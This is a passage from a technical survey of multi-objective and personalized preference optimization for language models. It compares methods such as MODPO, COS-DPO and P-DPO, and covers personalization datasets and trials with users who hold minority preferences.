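| 0.5 | −0.50 | 1% | −0.30 | 5% |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 12% | −0.05 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 73% | 0.19 | 87% |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 98% | 0.44 | 99% |

With either method, nearly all of the change for this pair happens between weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Other pairs switch at other weights, so a policy's behavior across many prompts should change more gradually.

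MODPO needs a separate policy for each weight setting, though developers train the reward models for the other objectives only once. In a safety task, training one policy took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning on the same weighted rewards. For long answers to questions, it took 9.4 hours, compared with 34.0. When pretrained reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning, and better than those from weighted losses. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness, possibly because a policy can easily be harmless by refusing to answer. Zhou and colleagues used only automatic evaluators, so they did not test whether people would notice or want the differences.

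### Trade-offs that linear weights miss

Training policies at many weight settings approximates the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve without another getting worse. Researchers often summarize a front by its hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the policies cover above a chosen reference point. For example, policies that score (6, 2) and (2, 6) cover an area of 20 above (0, 0), which is two rectangles of area 12 each minus their overlap of 4.

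Linear weights cannot find every point on some fronts. Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). None beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the front. If the weights sum to 1, the compromise policy (4, 4) always has a weighted score of 4, while one of the extremes always scores at least 5, so no weights select the compromise. If it scored (6, 6) instead, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this geometrically. Each set of weights corresponds to a straight line, or a plane when there are more objectives, that touches the front from outside and so can reach the parts that bulge outward but not the points in a dent.

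A language policy can partly get around the problem by choosing between the two extremes at random. A coin flip gives an average score of (5, 5), which beats the compromise on both objectives. If the policy could represent every distribution over responses, the set of average scores it could achieve would be convex. But a user who wants the compromise never receives it, as with the earlier random choice between long and short summaries.

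Lu and colleagues change the reward during training instead, increasing it whenever a new version of the policy expands the hypervolume. With weights that favored accuracy, one reinforcement learning algorithm's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and its answers became slightly shorter and clearer. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. This training explores the front more widely but doesn't let users choose a point on it.

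### Policies that take weights as input

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *COS-DPO*, replace the family of policies with a single conditional policy π(y|x, w). Small neural networks turn the weights into a mask, which rescales a learned prefix of eight vectors placed before the prompt. The prefix works like the soft prompt in P-DPO, except that the system computes it from the weights instead of looking it up for a user. Each training step draws new weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of numbers that sum to one, and minimizes

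Σ_i w_i L_i(π(·|x, w)),

where L_i is the DPO loss on objective i. This is loss weighting again, so even a perfectly trained COS-DPO policy would follow the right-hand columns of the table above rather than the MODPO columns.

On a safety dataset with two objectives, Ren and colleagues compared one conditional policy with policies trained separately at 11 weight settings. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the conditional policy reached a hypervolume of 0.1689 after 2.4 hours of training, and the separate policies reached 0.1687 after 26 hours. With the much smaller GPT-2, the conditional policy had the higher hypervolume, 0.194 against 0.177. These hypervolumes are computed from losses on held-out comparisons, so they show that the weights change how the policy ranks existing responses, but not how much the weights change what it writes.

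Developers can also adjust β after training. If β doubles, the optimal policy's log-probabilities move halfway back to those of the reference policy, so blending the two models' outputs has the same effect as retraining with the new β. Users could then have one control for the balance between objectives and another for how far the policy departs from the reference policy.

Some methods ask for a level instead of a weight. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, put tags in the prompt that request, for example, a helpfulness of 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. They first fine-tune the model on responses tagged with their actual scores. Then they rank pairs of responses by

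R = Σ_i ω_i g_i,

where ω_i is the weight of objective i. If the prompt sets no level for an objective, g_i is the response's score p_i. If the prompt asks for level c_i, g_i is −λ_i |p_i − c_i|, a penalty for missing it, with λ_i setting its strength. The response with the higher R becomes the preferred one, and training minimizes the DPO loss with the requested levels c in the prompt of both the policy and the reference policy.

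Suppose response A scores 5 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty, while B scores 3 for both. Without a requested level, A wins. If the prompt requests a helpfulness of 3 and the penalty strength is 1, A gets −2 for missing that level by 2 points and 4 for honesty, for a total of 2. B matches the level, so it gets 0 + 3 = 3 and wins. Weighting both terms equally doesn't change this order. The policy can predict both preference labels only by using the requested level in the prompt. Requesting levels can also select a compromise on a non-convex part of the Pareto front, because a response loses points for missing the requested level even if it scores above it.

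The tags had a strong effect on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table gives the scores GPT-4 assigned, from 1 to 10, on a different benchmark for each objective.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Helpfulness tag | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty tag | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
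| Harmlessness tag | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, well above both baselines, but only by using the matching tag on each benchmark. No single tag averages higher than Curry-DPO, a variant of DPO that orders its training data. The experiment is good evidence that users can steer the policy, but weaker evidence that the method reduces the conflict between objectives, since a deployed system would need the right tag for each prompt.

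### When the weights affect only the training targets

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, propose a method called λ-DPO that also draws random weights during training. For each prompt, it takes several responses and a target distribution over them for every objective, and minimizes

−Σ_i p^λ(y_i|x) log P_θ(y_i|x), where p^λ = Σ_k λ_k p_k.

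P_θ compares the responses' implicit rewards, and λ holds the objective weights. The weights change the target p^λ but are not an input to the policy. Because the loss is linear in λ, sampling the weights at random gives the same expected gradient as fixing them at their average. With four objectives and uniform sampling, the average is 0.25 for each objective.

Sun and colleagues state that users can personalize the output at inference by changing λ, without changing the model's parameters. But as the formulas define it, the trained policy has no input for λ, so changing λ at inference would not affect the output. Their experiments don't test the claim, because they trained a separate 1-billion-parameter Llama model for each weighting. On six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the models with all the weight on one objective averaged 45.5% to 45.8%, and the model with equal weights averaged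 46.2%.

The method's learned scheduler, which favors weights that should raise benchmark scores, increased the average to 46.8%. The ten weight settings in Sun and colleagues' worked example average about 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25 for the four objectives, so the scheduler is in effect another nearly equal fixed mixture. Supplying λ to the policy, as COS-DPO does with its weights, would make it possible to steer the policy between objectives.

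### Merging separately trained models

Another approach trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. This takes no further training for a new setting. The optimal policies have a convenient property that explains why it might work. If π_i is the optimal policy for objective i, and all of them share β and the reference policy, then

log π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i log π_i(y|x) + a constant that depends on x.

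Averaging the models' log-probabilities for complete responses would give exactly the policy that maximizes the weighted reward. Averaging their parameters gives the same result only to the extent that log-probabilities change linearly as the parameters move from one model to another, which is more plausible when the models have moved only a short way from a shared starting point. Multi-objective decoding instead averages the models' predictions for each next token, which requires running every model throughout generation.

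Merging has usually done worse than direct training. MODPO beat merged DPO models in Zhou and colleagues' synthetic safety test. In Ren and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, merging had a hypervolume of 0.143, compared with 0.169 for the conditional policy. Merging seems to work better between models that are close. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained MODPO policies at helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then merged them to try to imitate policies trained directly at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

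Over the target weights other than 0.5, the scores from merging the two nearest policies differed from the directly trained policy's by 1.14 points on average, compared with 1.69 for using the nearest policy alone. In half of the comparisons, merging showed no detectable difference from direct training. At a helpfulness weight of 0.9, however, the merged policy was much less helpful than the directly trained one. Every target weight lay exactly halfway between the weights of two trained policies, so the test does not show how well merging works in other proportions.

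### Covering trade-offs and obeying weights

Hypervolume measures which trade-offs are available, but it doesn't measure controllability, which is whether changing the weights moves the output in the intended direction. In the earlier example, policies scoring (6, 2) and (2, 6) cover an area of 20 even if the system gives each user the wrong one.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested the difference in three computer games, with agents that were not language models. One agent received weights for three objectives, and two others did not receive them. An ordinary agent without weights had the larger hypervolume in two of the games: 1.33 against 0.37 in a team battle game, and 1.17 against 1.02 in Snake. Only in Tetris did the agent with weights win, by 0.43 to 0.13.

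They then measured the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the agent's score for it. A value of 1 means the score always rose as the weight increased, and −1 means the score always fell.

| Game | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team battle | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Snake | −0.16 | −0.66 | 0.96 |
| Tetris | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

In Snake, the second objective rewarded eating the remains of other snakes, but giving it more weight tended to reduce the agent's score on it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in how they designed the reward. An average over the three objectives would hide this failure, so they recommend reporting the correlation for each objective separately.

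Rank correlation does not measure how large the changes are, so a policy whose helpfulness rose by a tiny amount at every step would still score a perfect 1. Evaluating a steerable language model therefore requires measuring the correlations, the size of the changes and the quality of the responses at each setting.

### Which objectives conflict

Offering users a choice between two objectives makes sense only if improving one harms the other. Tsoi and Dönmez tested whether two measures can predict this before training. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which the two objectives favor different responses. The second is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on responses from the reference policy. They then trained MODPO policies at several weights and checked whether these scored higher than the reference policy on both objectives. Helpfulness was always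 the first objective.

| Dataset and second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer, complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer, longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| HelpSteer, shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
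| UltraFeedback, instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The predictions worked well for HelpSteer, whose scores come from people. A single policy can improve both helpfulness and correctness, so users don't need a control for choosing between them. Helpfulness and brevity conflict, and changing the weight shifted the policy from one to the other.

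The predictions failed for UltraFeedback, whose scores come from GPT-4. The second objective got worse at every weight despite the high correlations. Much of this apparent conflict may come from poor text generation. Some policies produced almost 1,000 words per response, and more than 95% of their responses repeated at least one four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated responses from the same policies with limits on repetition, the UltraFeedback responses became 59% shorter and their scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, while the HelpSteer scores barely changed.

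The same reward model scored both sets of answers, so it is unclear whether the new ones were better or the reward model just gives repetitive answers lower scores. The experiments on the two datasets also used different base models, and each policy was trained only once. The results therefore do not establish that the predictions worked for HelpSteer because of human labels.

The conflict rate also limits how much a conditional DPO policy can learn about weights. If one response is better on both objectives, it has the higher weighted reward whatever the weights are, so the pair always gets the same label. With helpfulness and correctness, only 3% of the pairs could change labels. The rest train the policy to produce better responses without training it to adjust them to the weights.

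### Which weights to train on

A conditional policy also has to be trained on the settings that users will choose, some of which are harder to learn than others. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) found that no fixed way of sampling weights worked for every pair of objectives. They compared three Dirichlet distributions, which favored extreme weights, treated all weights equally or favored balanced ones. The one favoring balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the policy produced only a narrow range of trade-offs.

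MAESTRO writes the objective weights into the prompt as percentages and trains the policy by reinforcement learning. After each round, it shifts the sampling distribution toward the weights on which the policy currently performs worst. To keep objectives with larger reward values from dominating this choice, it compares responses by approximate rank within a batch instead of by raw reward.

The table gives harmlessness and helpfulness results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column is the weighted reward at each method's worst setting. Rewarded Soups merges one model per objective, and Bone Soups merges models each trained on an uneven mixture of objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target reward values in the prompt, and Panacea builds the objective weights into the model's layers.

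| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Worst-served setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Training a separate policy for each of 11 settings took 102 GPU hours. MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues scored the same responses with reward models not used in training, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse. On a summarization task whose two objectives hardly conflicted, MAESTRO only matched Bone Soups on hypervolume and did worse at the worst-served setting.

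Lee and colleagues also report the gap between the best- and worst-served settings, but warn that a small gap can mean the policy ignores the weights. A setting here is a set of weights, not a group of people, and the gap does not reflect how many users would choose those weights.

The findings may not fully apply to DPO. COS-DPO samples from a fixed Dirichlet distribution and could neglect difficult settings in the same way, but nobody has tested this. Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO, which puts the weights in the prompt and trains on newly sampled pairs with the DPO loss. In their tests it produced nearly the same trade-off at every weight, although MO-ODPO's developers had reported a wide range with a larger model and longer training. The DPO loss depends on which response has the higher weighted reward but not on the size of the difference, so it may provide too little information about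 the weights when the model's responses are similar.

### Who sets the weights

In most of these experiments, researchers rather than users chose a grid of weights. Some methods set the weights without human input. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the model's own confidence. For each objective, it averages the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of a response, samples a number around that average and converts the results into weights. Average probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give weights of about 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 before the random variation. This can balance training, but a model's confidence in its wording does not measure what users value.

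Even when users set the weights, the developer decides what those weights mean. If the developer in the first example doubled the scale of the harmlessness reward, the helpfulness weight at which the policy switches from B to A would rise from 0.67 to 0.80, although nobody's preferences had changed. The names of objectives can also mislead users. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the classifier that defines "humor" in practice rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations.

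Weights also let users override the interests of other users and third parties. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that a control for balancing helpfulness against harmlessness can make a model less safe if someone sets it too far toward helpfulness. They argue that the people affected should decide which trade-offs users can adjust, and that measurements such as the conflict rate can only help identify candidates. For instance, a developer might let users freely choose answer length but restrict the range of harmlessness weights.

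### Preferences outside the named objectives

Suppose a user, unlike most users, dislikes bullet points, and the only objectives are helpfulness and harmlessness. If a bulleted answer and a plain one score equally on both, their weighted rewards are equal for any choice of weights, so changing the weights can't make the policy favor the plain answer. If most annotators find bullet points slightly more helpful, the user can avoid them only by accepting answers that are less helpful in other ways.

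A named objective can also reward the opposite of what a user wants. Weights cannot be negative, so a user who wants short answers cannot use an objective that rewards length. Tsoi and Dönmez had to reverse the sign of the length reward and train separate policies to steer toward brevity. Some preferences, such as wanting the most helpful answer that meets a minimum safety standard, do not fit a weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine linearly. Target levels handle the minimum-safety case better than weights do.

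A less visible problem arises when people disagree about what an objective means. Developers usually train one harmlessness reward model on everyone's judgments, so it mostly reflects the majority's view, as pooled DPO does. A minority that finds different things offensive can ask for more harmlessness, but it will get more of what the majority considers harmless.

Letting users name their own objectives might help. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on one pair of objectives and then used the prompt to ask for a different pair. This produced a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide as the same prompts did with the untrained model. But both pairs included helpfulness, so only one objective was new, and it was a common one that the base model could already recognize. Developers could check whether the existing objectives leave anyone out by fitting weights to some of each annotator's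 past choices and looking for people whose remaining choices those weights predict poorly.

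## Whether minority users gain, and at what cost

To establish that a method recovers a minority user's preferences, researchers need to show that it predicts that user's held-out choices better than pooled DPO does and that the user prefers the text it generates. They also need to finalize the method, including how it picks a policy for each user, before they see the test results.

Earlier experiments left doubt about whether minority users gain. P-DPO raised accuracy for its three minority workers from 25% to 94% but generated empty summaries for them. EM-DPO's gain for Britain, its smallest group, depended on scoring each country with the policy that turned out to suit it best. FSPO's trial reported an average across 50 people, which can rise even if nobody with unusual tastes benefits.

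Overall accuracy can also mislead. If a user agrees with the majority on 85% of pairs, a model that always predicts the majority's choice scores 85% for that user while getting every disagreement wrong. If a user disagrees on most pairs, the same model scores below 50%. Raising that score to 50% only means the model has stopped favoring what the user dislikes.

### Whose preferences the datasets contain

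Most of the evidence comes from five datasets, and in two of them the "users" are not people. For three of the five, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, counted the pairs on which any user disagreed with the majority and the pairs on which at least 30% did. They defined a minority user as one who agreed with the majority vote less than 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Who made the choices | Comparisons per user | Disagreement |
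|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | Paid workers | About 6,600 for the five most active | Any dissent on 49% of pairs, at least 30% dissent on 27% |
| P-SOUPS | GPT-4 following six instructions | 8,000 to 9,400 | Any dissent on 100%, at least 30% dissent on 98% |
| PersonalLLM | Eight existing reward models | At least 40,000 | Any dissent on 87%, at least 30% dissent on 16% |
| PRISM | About 1,500 people | Median of 19 | One annotator per prompt, so no direct measure |
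| Community Alignment | 3,603 people | Median of 67 | Measurable on 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators |

By this definition, the first three datasets contain only one minority user, a reward model in PersonalLLM that agreed with the majority on 33% of pairs. The five TL;DR workers agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time. In P-SOUPS, all users agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time, because the six instructions form three pairs of opposites. If opposites disagree on every pair of responses, the vote is always tied at three to three. P-SOUPS therefore has no minority users under this definition, even though it has the most disagreement of the three datasets.

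PRISM has many real annotators but little data on each, and two annotators almost never judge the same responses. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) requires that overlap, so the researchers used language models to supply the missing judgments. Community Alignment, released by Meta researchers in 2025, has the overlap and more data per person. If a group made up 5% of annotators and its members were as active as everyone else, it would contribute about 1,360 comparisons to PRISM and 11,700 to Community Alignment.

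More annotators do not help if none of the responses reflects what a minority wants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Community Alignment, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Participants chose between chatbot responses that expressed different values, such as religious or secular advice about grief. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of them. When four responses to a prompt were sampled from one model, an average of only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values.

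They then tested whether DPO could learn such values from PRISM. A GPT-4o judge relabeled the dataset so that the preferred response was always the one closer to a chosen value. Even with these labels, the trained policies did little better than the original model. The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional response to 60%. Training on responses generated this way produced win rates of roughly 70% to 90% for the fine-tuning methods, including DPO. Because the same judge labeled the data and scored the results, these rates do not measure how much people would like the text, but they do show that PRISM's responses were too similar to teach the policy some common preferences, regardless of who labeled them.

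### Eight methods compared user by user

Dong and colleagues compared eight ways to predict a user's choices on TL;DR, P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM:

- an existing reward model without further training
- a pooled reward model trained on everyone's choices
- an individual reward model for each user
- a conditional reward model with the user's identifier written in the prompt
- a shared personalized reward model, which learns an embedding for each user with the same two-part loss as P-DPO
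- VPL, which compresses a user's past choices into a vector
- group preference optimization (GPO), which trains a small network to predict new choices from numerical representations of past ones
- retrieval, which shows a language model the user's three most relevant past comparisons

Most of these used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives average accuracy with the largest training sets.

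| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Retrieval | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Pooled | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Conditional | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| VPL | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPO | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Individual | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Shared personalized | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The shared personalized model had the highest average on all three datasets, and on P-SOUPS it beat the conditional model by 36 points. On TL;DR, the only dataset with real people, it beat the pooled model by 4 points and the existing reward model by 3. Individual models did slightly worse than the pooled model on that dataset. Large gains therefore appeared only with simulated users, whose preferences stay fixed.

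The shared model also needs enough data to tell users apart. With 1,000 training samples from P-SOUPS, it scored 0.55, compared with 0.74 for individual models.

Averages for PersonalLLM conceal what happened to the minority user, who is user 8 in the next table.

| User | Existing reward model | Retrieval | Pooled | Conditional | VPL | GPO | Individual | Shared personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
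| 1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
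| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The pooled model's accuracy for user 8 was 0.35, almost exactly what it would get by always predicting the majority's choice. An individual model doubled this to 0.71. The shared personalized model reached only 0.57, although it was the best method for six of the other seven users. Simply reversing the pooled model's predictions would have been more accurate for user 8, at 0.65, than the shared personalized model.

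One possible reason is that seven of the eight users shape most of what the shared model learns, and the generic part of its loss also trains it on the pooled preference. P-DPO recovered its minority workers' choices much more fully, but those workers were three of the ten and differed from the others only in the length they preferred.

GPO did best for user 8, at 0.81, but fell below chance for users 2 and 7. A developer could give user 8 GPO and everyone else the shared model, but would have to choose this combination using a separate set of each user's comparisons, because the table contains test results. VPL's scores match the pooled model's for all eight users, which suggests that VPL ignored the user vector, the same collapse that Kim and Kim found.

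Dong and colleagues state that only individual and shared personalized models improved results for all eight users. This is true relative to the existing reward model, but compared with the pooled model, individual models did worse for users 2 and 3, and the shared model only tied for user 5. The averages of these scores are closer to the results with 10,000 training samples than to those with 100,000, so more data might help user 8 further. The experiment included only one minority user, who was simulated, so it cannot show how often either method would protect real minorities.

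### Adapting to a new user

Dong and colleagues ran a test in which each new PersonalLLM user supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. They left out the shared personalized model because it has no embedding for new users.

| Method | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, no adaptation | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model of the most similar known user | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Pooled model fine-tuned on the new choices | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
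| GPO | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Individual models trained on full datasets scored 0.85, and GPO matched that score with 100 comparisons. Even 30 comparisons is more than the median participant in PRISM provided, though it is less than half of what the median participant in Community Alignment provided.

These results are also averages, which can hide poor results for individual users, as GPO's results for two known users show. PersonalLLM can also create new users by blending the scores of its reward models. If the test used such blends, every new user's tastes lay between those of known users, which makes adapting to them easier than adapting to a person unlike anyone in the training data.

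### Losses on safety and reasoning

Training on personal tastes can damage other abilities. Dong and colleagues call this a personalization tax and report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. They fine-tuned an existing reward model on each dataset and tested it with *RewardBench* (2024), a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A safety score of 0.92 means the model ranked the better response higher in 92% of the safety pairs.

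| Training data and method | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Harder chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| PersonalLLM, individual | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| TL;DR, pooled | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| TL;DR, individual | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

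The largest drop for individual models was 20 points, on ordinary chat after training on P-SOUPS. Their safety score fell by 10 points and their reasoning score by 7. Pooled models lost more than individual models in every comparison. With P-SOUPS, they lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning.

Fine-tuning on this kind of data seems to cause these losses, especially when users' choices contradict one another. Personalization is not the main cause, since models that ignored the user lost more. Ranking a safety pair wrongly is still serious, and individual models trained on P-SOUPS made more than twice as many of these errors as the original model. The published table omits the shared personalized model and does not show whether the minority user's own model lost more than the others.

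### From ranking responses to writing them

The results from Dong and colleagues all concern predictions of choices. They apply most directly to the implicit reward of a P-DPO policy, which comes from the same kind of loss. A P-DPO policy may also rank responses less accurately for a rare user than for the majority. The safety losses are less likely to be the same size, because DPO penalizes departures from the reference policy and ordinary reward-model training does not.

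Better rankings may not lead to better text. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this with Pref-LaMP, a dataset of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave them. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained with P-DPO, ranked 77.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but the titles it wrote were hardly closer to the researchers' own than the untrained model's were. It scored 40.7 for word overlap (ROUGE-1), compared with 40.3 for the untrained model, and slightly lower than the untrained model on ROUGE-L, which also considers word order.

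The task itself may be part of the explanation. The rejected title belongs to another paper on a similar subject, so a model can often pick the right one by checking which title fits the abstract, without any information about the author's style. A pooled reward model ranked 85% of pairs correctly, matching the best personalized one.

Rezk and colleagues also used reward models to guide generation, by adding each candidate token's reward to the language model's score for it. On TL;DR, a reward model's accuracy was only weakly related to how well the combined score ranked responses, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31. On Pref-LaMP, accuracy had no positive relation to the quality of the generated titles. For larger models, putting an author's relevant past examples in the prompt worked better than reward guidance. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised ROUGE-1 from 45.5 to 48.9,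 while the best reward-guided method reached 46.0.

The PRISM results suggest that personalization can help less with real people's preferences than with simulated ones. In a test with one comparison from each new user, the pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of choices correctly, and the personalized models predicted 52.8% to 74.3%. On the full test set, the pooled model's lead over the best personalized one was smaller, at 64.5% to 62.7%. A method can lower the average and still help a minority, but Rezk and colleagues did not report results for users with unusual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) examines the link between ranking and writing in another way, by comparing reward models' rankings with the performance of policies that use them.

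### Trials with real people

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no trial in which people with minority preferences judged text from a personalized DPO policy, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack part of this design.

The blind test with returning PRISM participants used P-DPO and real users, but its overall results do not show whether people with unusual preferences gained. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's tastes from 15 comparisons and tested the result on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%. Their method adjusts responses without training a policy for each user, and the sample is too small for a separate minority result.

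Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained separate DPO policies on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Across seven base models, liberal and White feedback produced text that scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than conservative and Black feedback, respectively. Women's feedback produced text that scored about 3 points lower for toxicity than men's feedback did.

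GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, and members of the groups did not judge the finished policies. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did. The two groups may therefore mean different things by the term, so a lower score from GPT-4o-mini does not show that Black users would like the text less. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so a policy for one group still averages over many different views.

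The same study found that discarding disagreement among raters weakened training. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for using majority votes and 0.039 for using only the cases where all raters agreed. Raters disagreed in 85% of cases, so requiring full agreement also left much less data, which probably explains part of the smaller reduction.

The largest trial with members of minority groups concerned language style. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them. They received suggestions in standard American English for one video and in their own group's way of speaking for the other. GPT-4 had written the suggestions in advance, and other participants had checked that the style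 was recognizable.

Speakers of African American English accepted more suggestions when they were written in standard English, and trusted them more. The differences were small (0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations), but these participants also clearly preferred the standard version when asked to choose. Speakers of Queer slang had no significant preference overall. They felt more connected to the version that used slang but found it more frustrating. A system that adapted to either group in this way would have offered many of its members a change they did not want. The trial did not test adapting to each person's choices, which might have worked better.

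Asking others to judge on a user's behalf is an imperfect substitute for asking the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had five language models write personalized responses using facts about real users. Three human annotators found 54.6% of these no better than generic responses, while language-model judges rated them more highly. However, the models had no training on personal preferences, and the annotators were guessing what someone else would like. Simulating the user may be no more reliable. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested models that imitated individual evaluators on two tasks, one of which was judging harmlessness, and reports that they did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicted each person's most frequent answer.

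*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that beat its standard version in every preference cluster on two datasets, but a language model judged the results.

Recruiting enough people for a trial of minority preferences is feasible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) collected evaluations of 28 ordinary chatbots from 23,404 participants in 22 demographic groups. A trial of minority preferences would need to select people by their past choices as well as their demographics. Detecting a 60% win rate over pooled DPO would take about 200 minority users if each makes one choice. If the minority is 5% of the population, finding them would mean screening about 4,000 people or inviting back those who qualify from a dataset the size of Community Alignment.

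## Overfitting to individual users

Personalization divides the training data among users, so most of what a model learns about one person must come from that person's own choices. The PRISM dataset contains 8,011 conversations from 1,500 people, or about five each. Li and colleagues used P-DPO to train user embeddings on this dataset. Each embedding has 40,960 numbers, or on average almost 7,700 for each of the user's conversations.

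Counting comparisons instead of conversations makes little difference. Li and colleagues had 6,431 training comparisons. Rezk and colleagues extracted about 22 per training user from the same dataset, which still leaves more than 1,800 parameters to learn from each comparison.

An embedding this large can fit almost any record of choices. For small changes to a user's offset o, the reward margin on comparison j is roughly

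m_j(0) + g_j · o,

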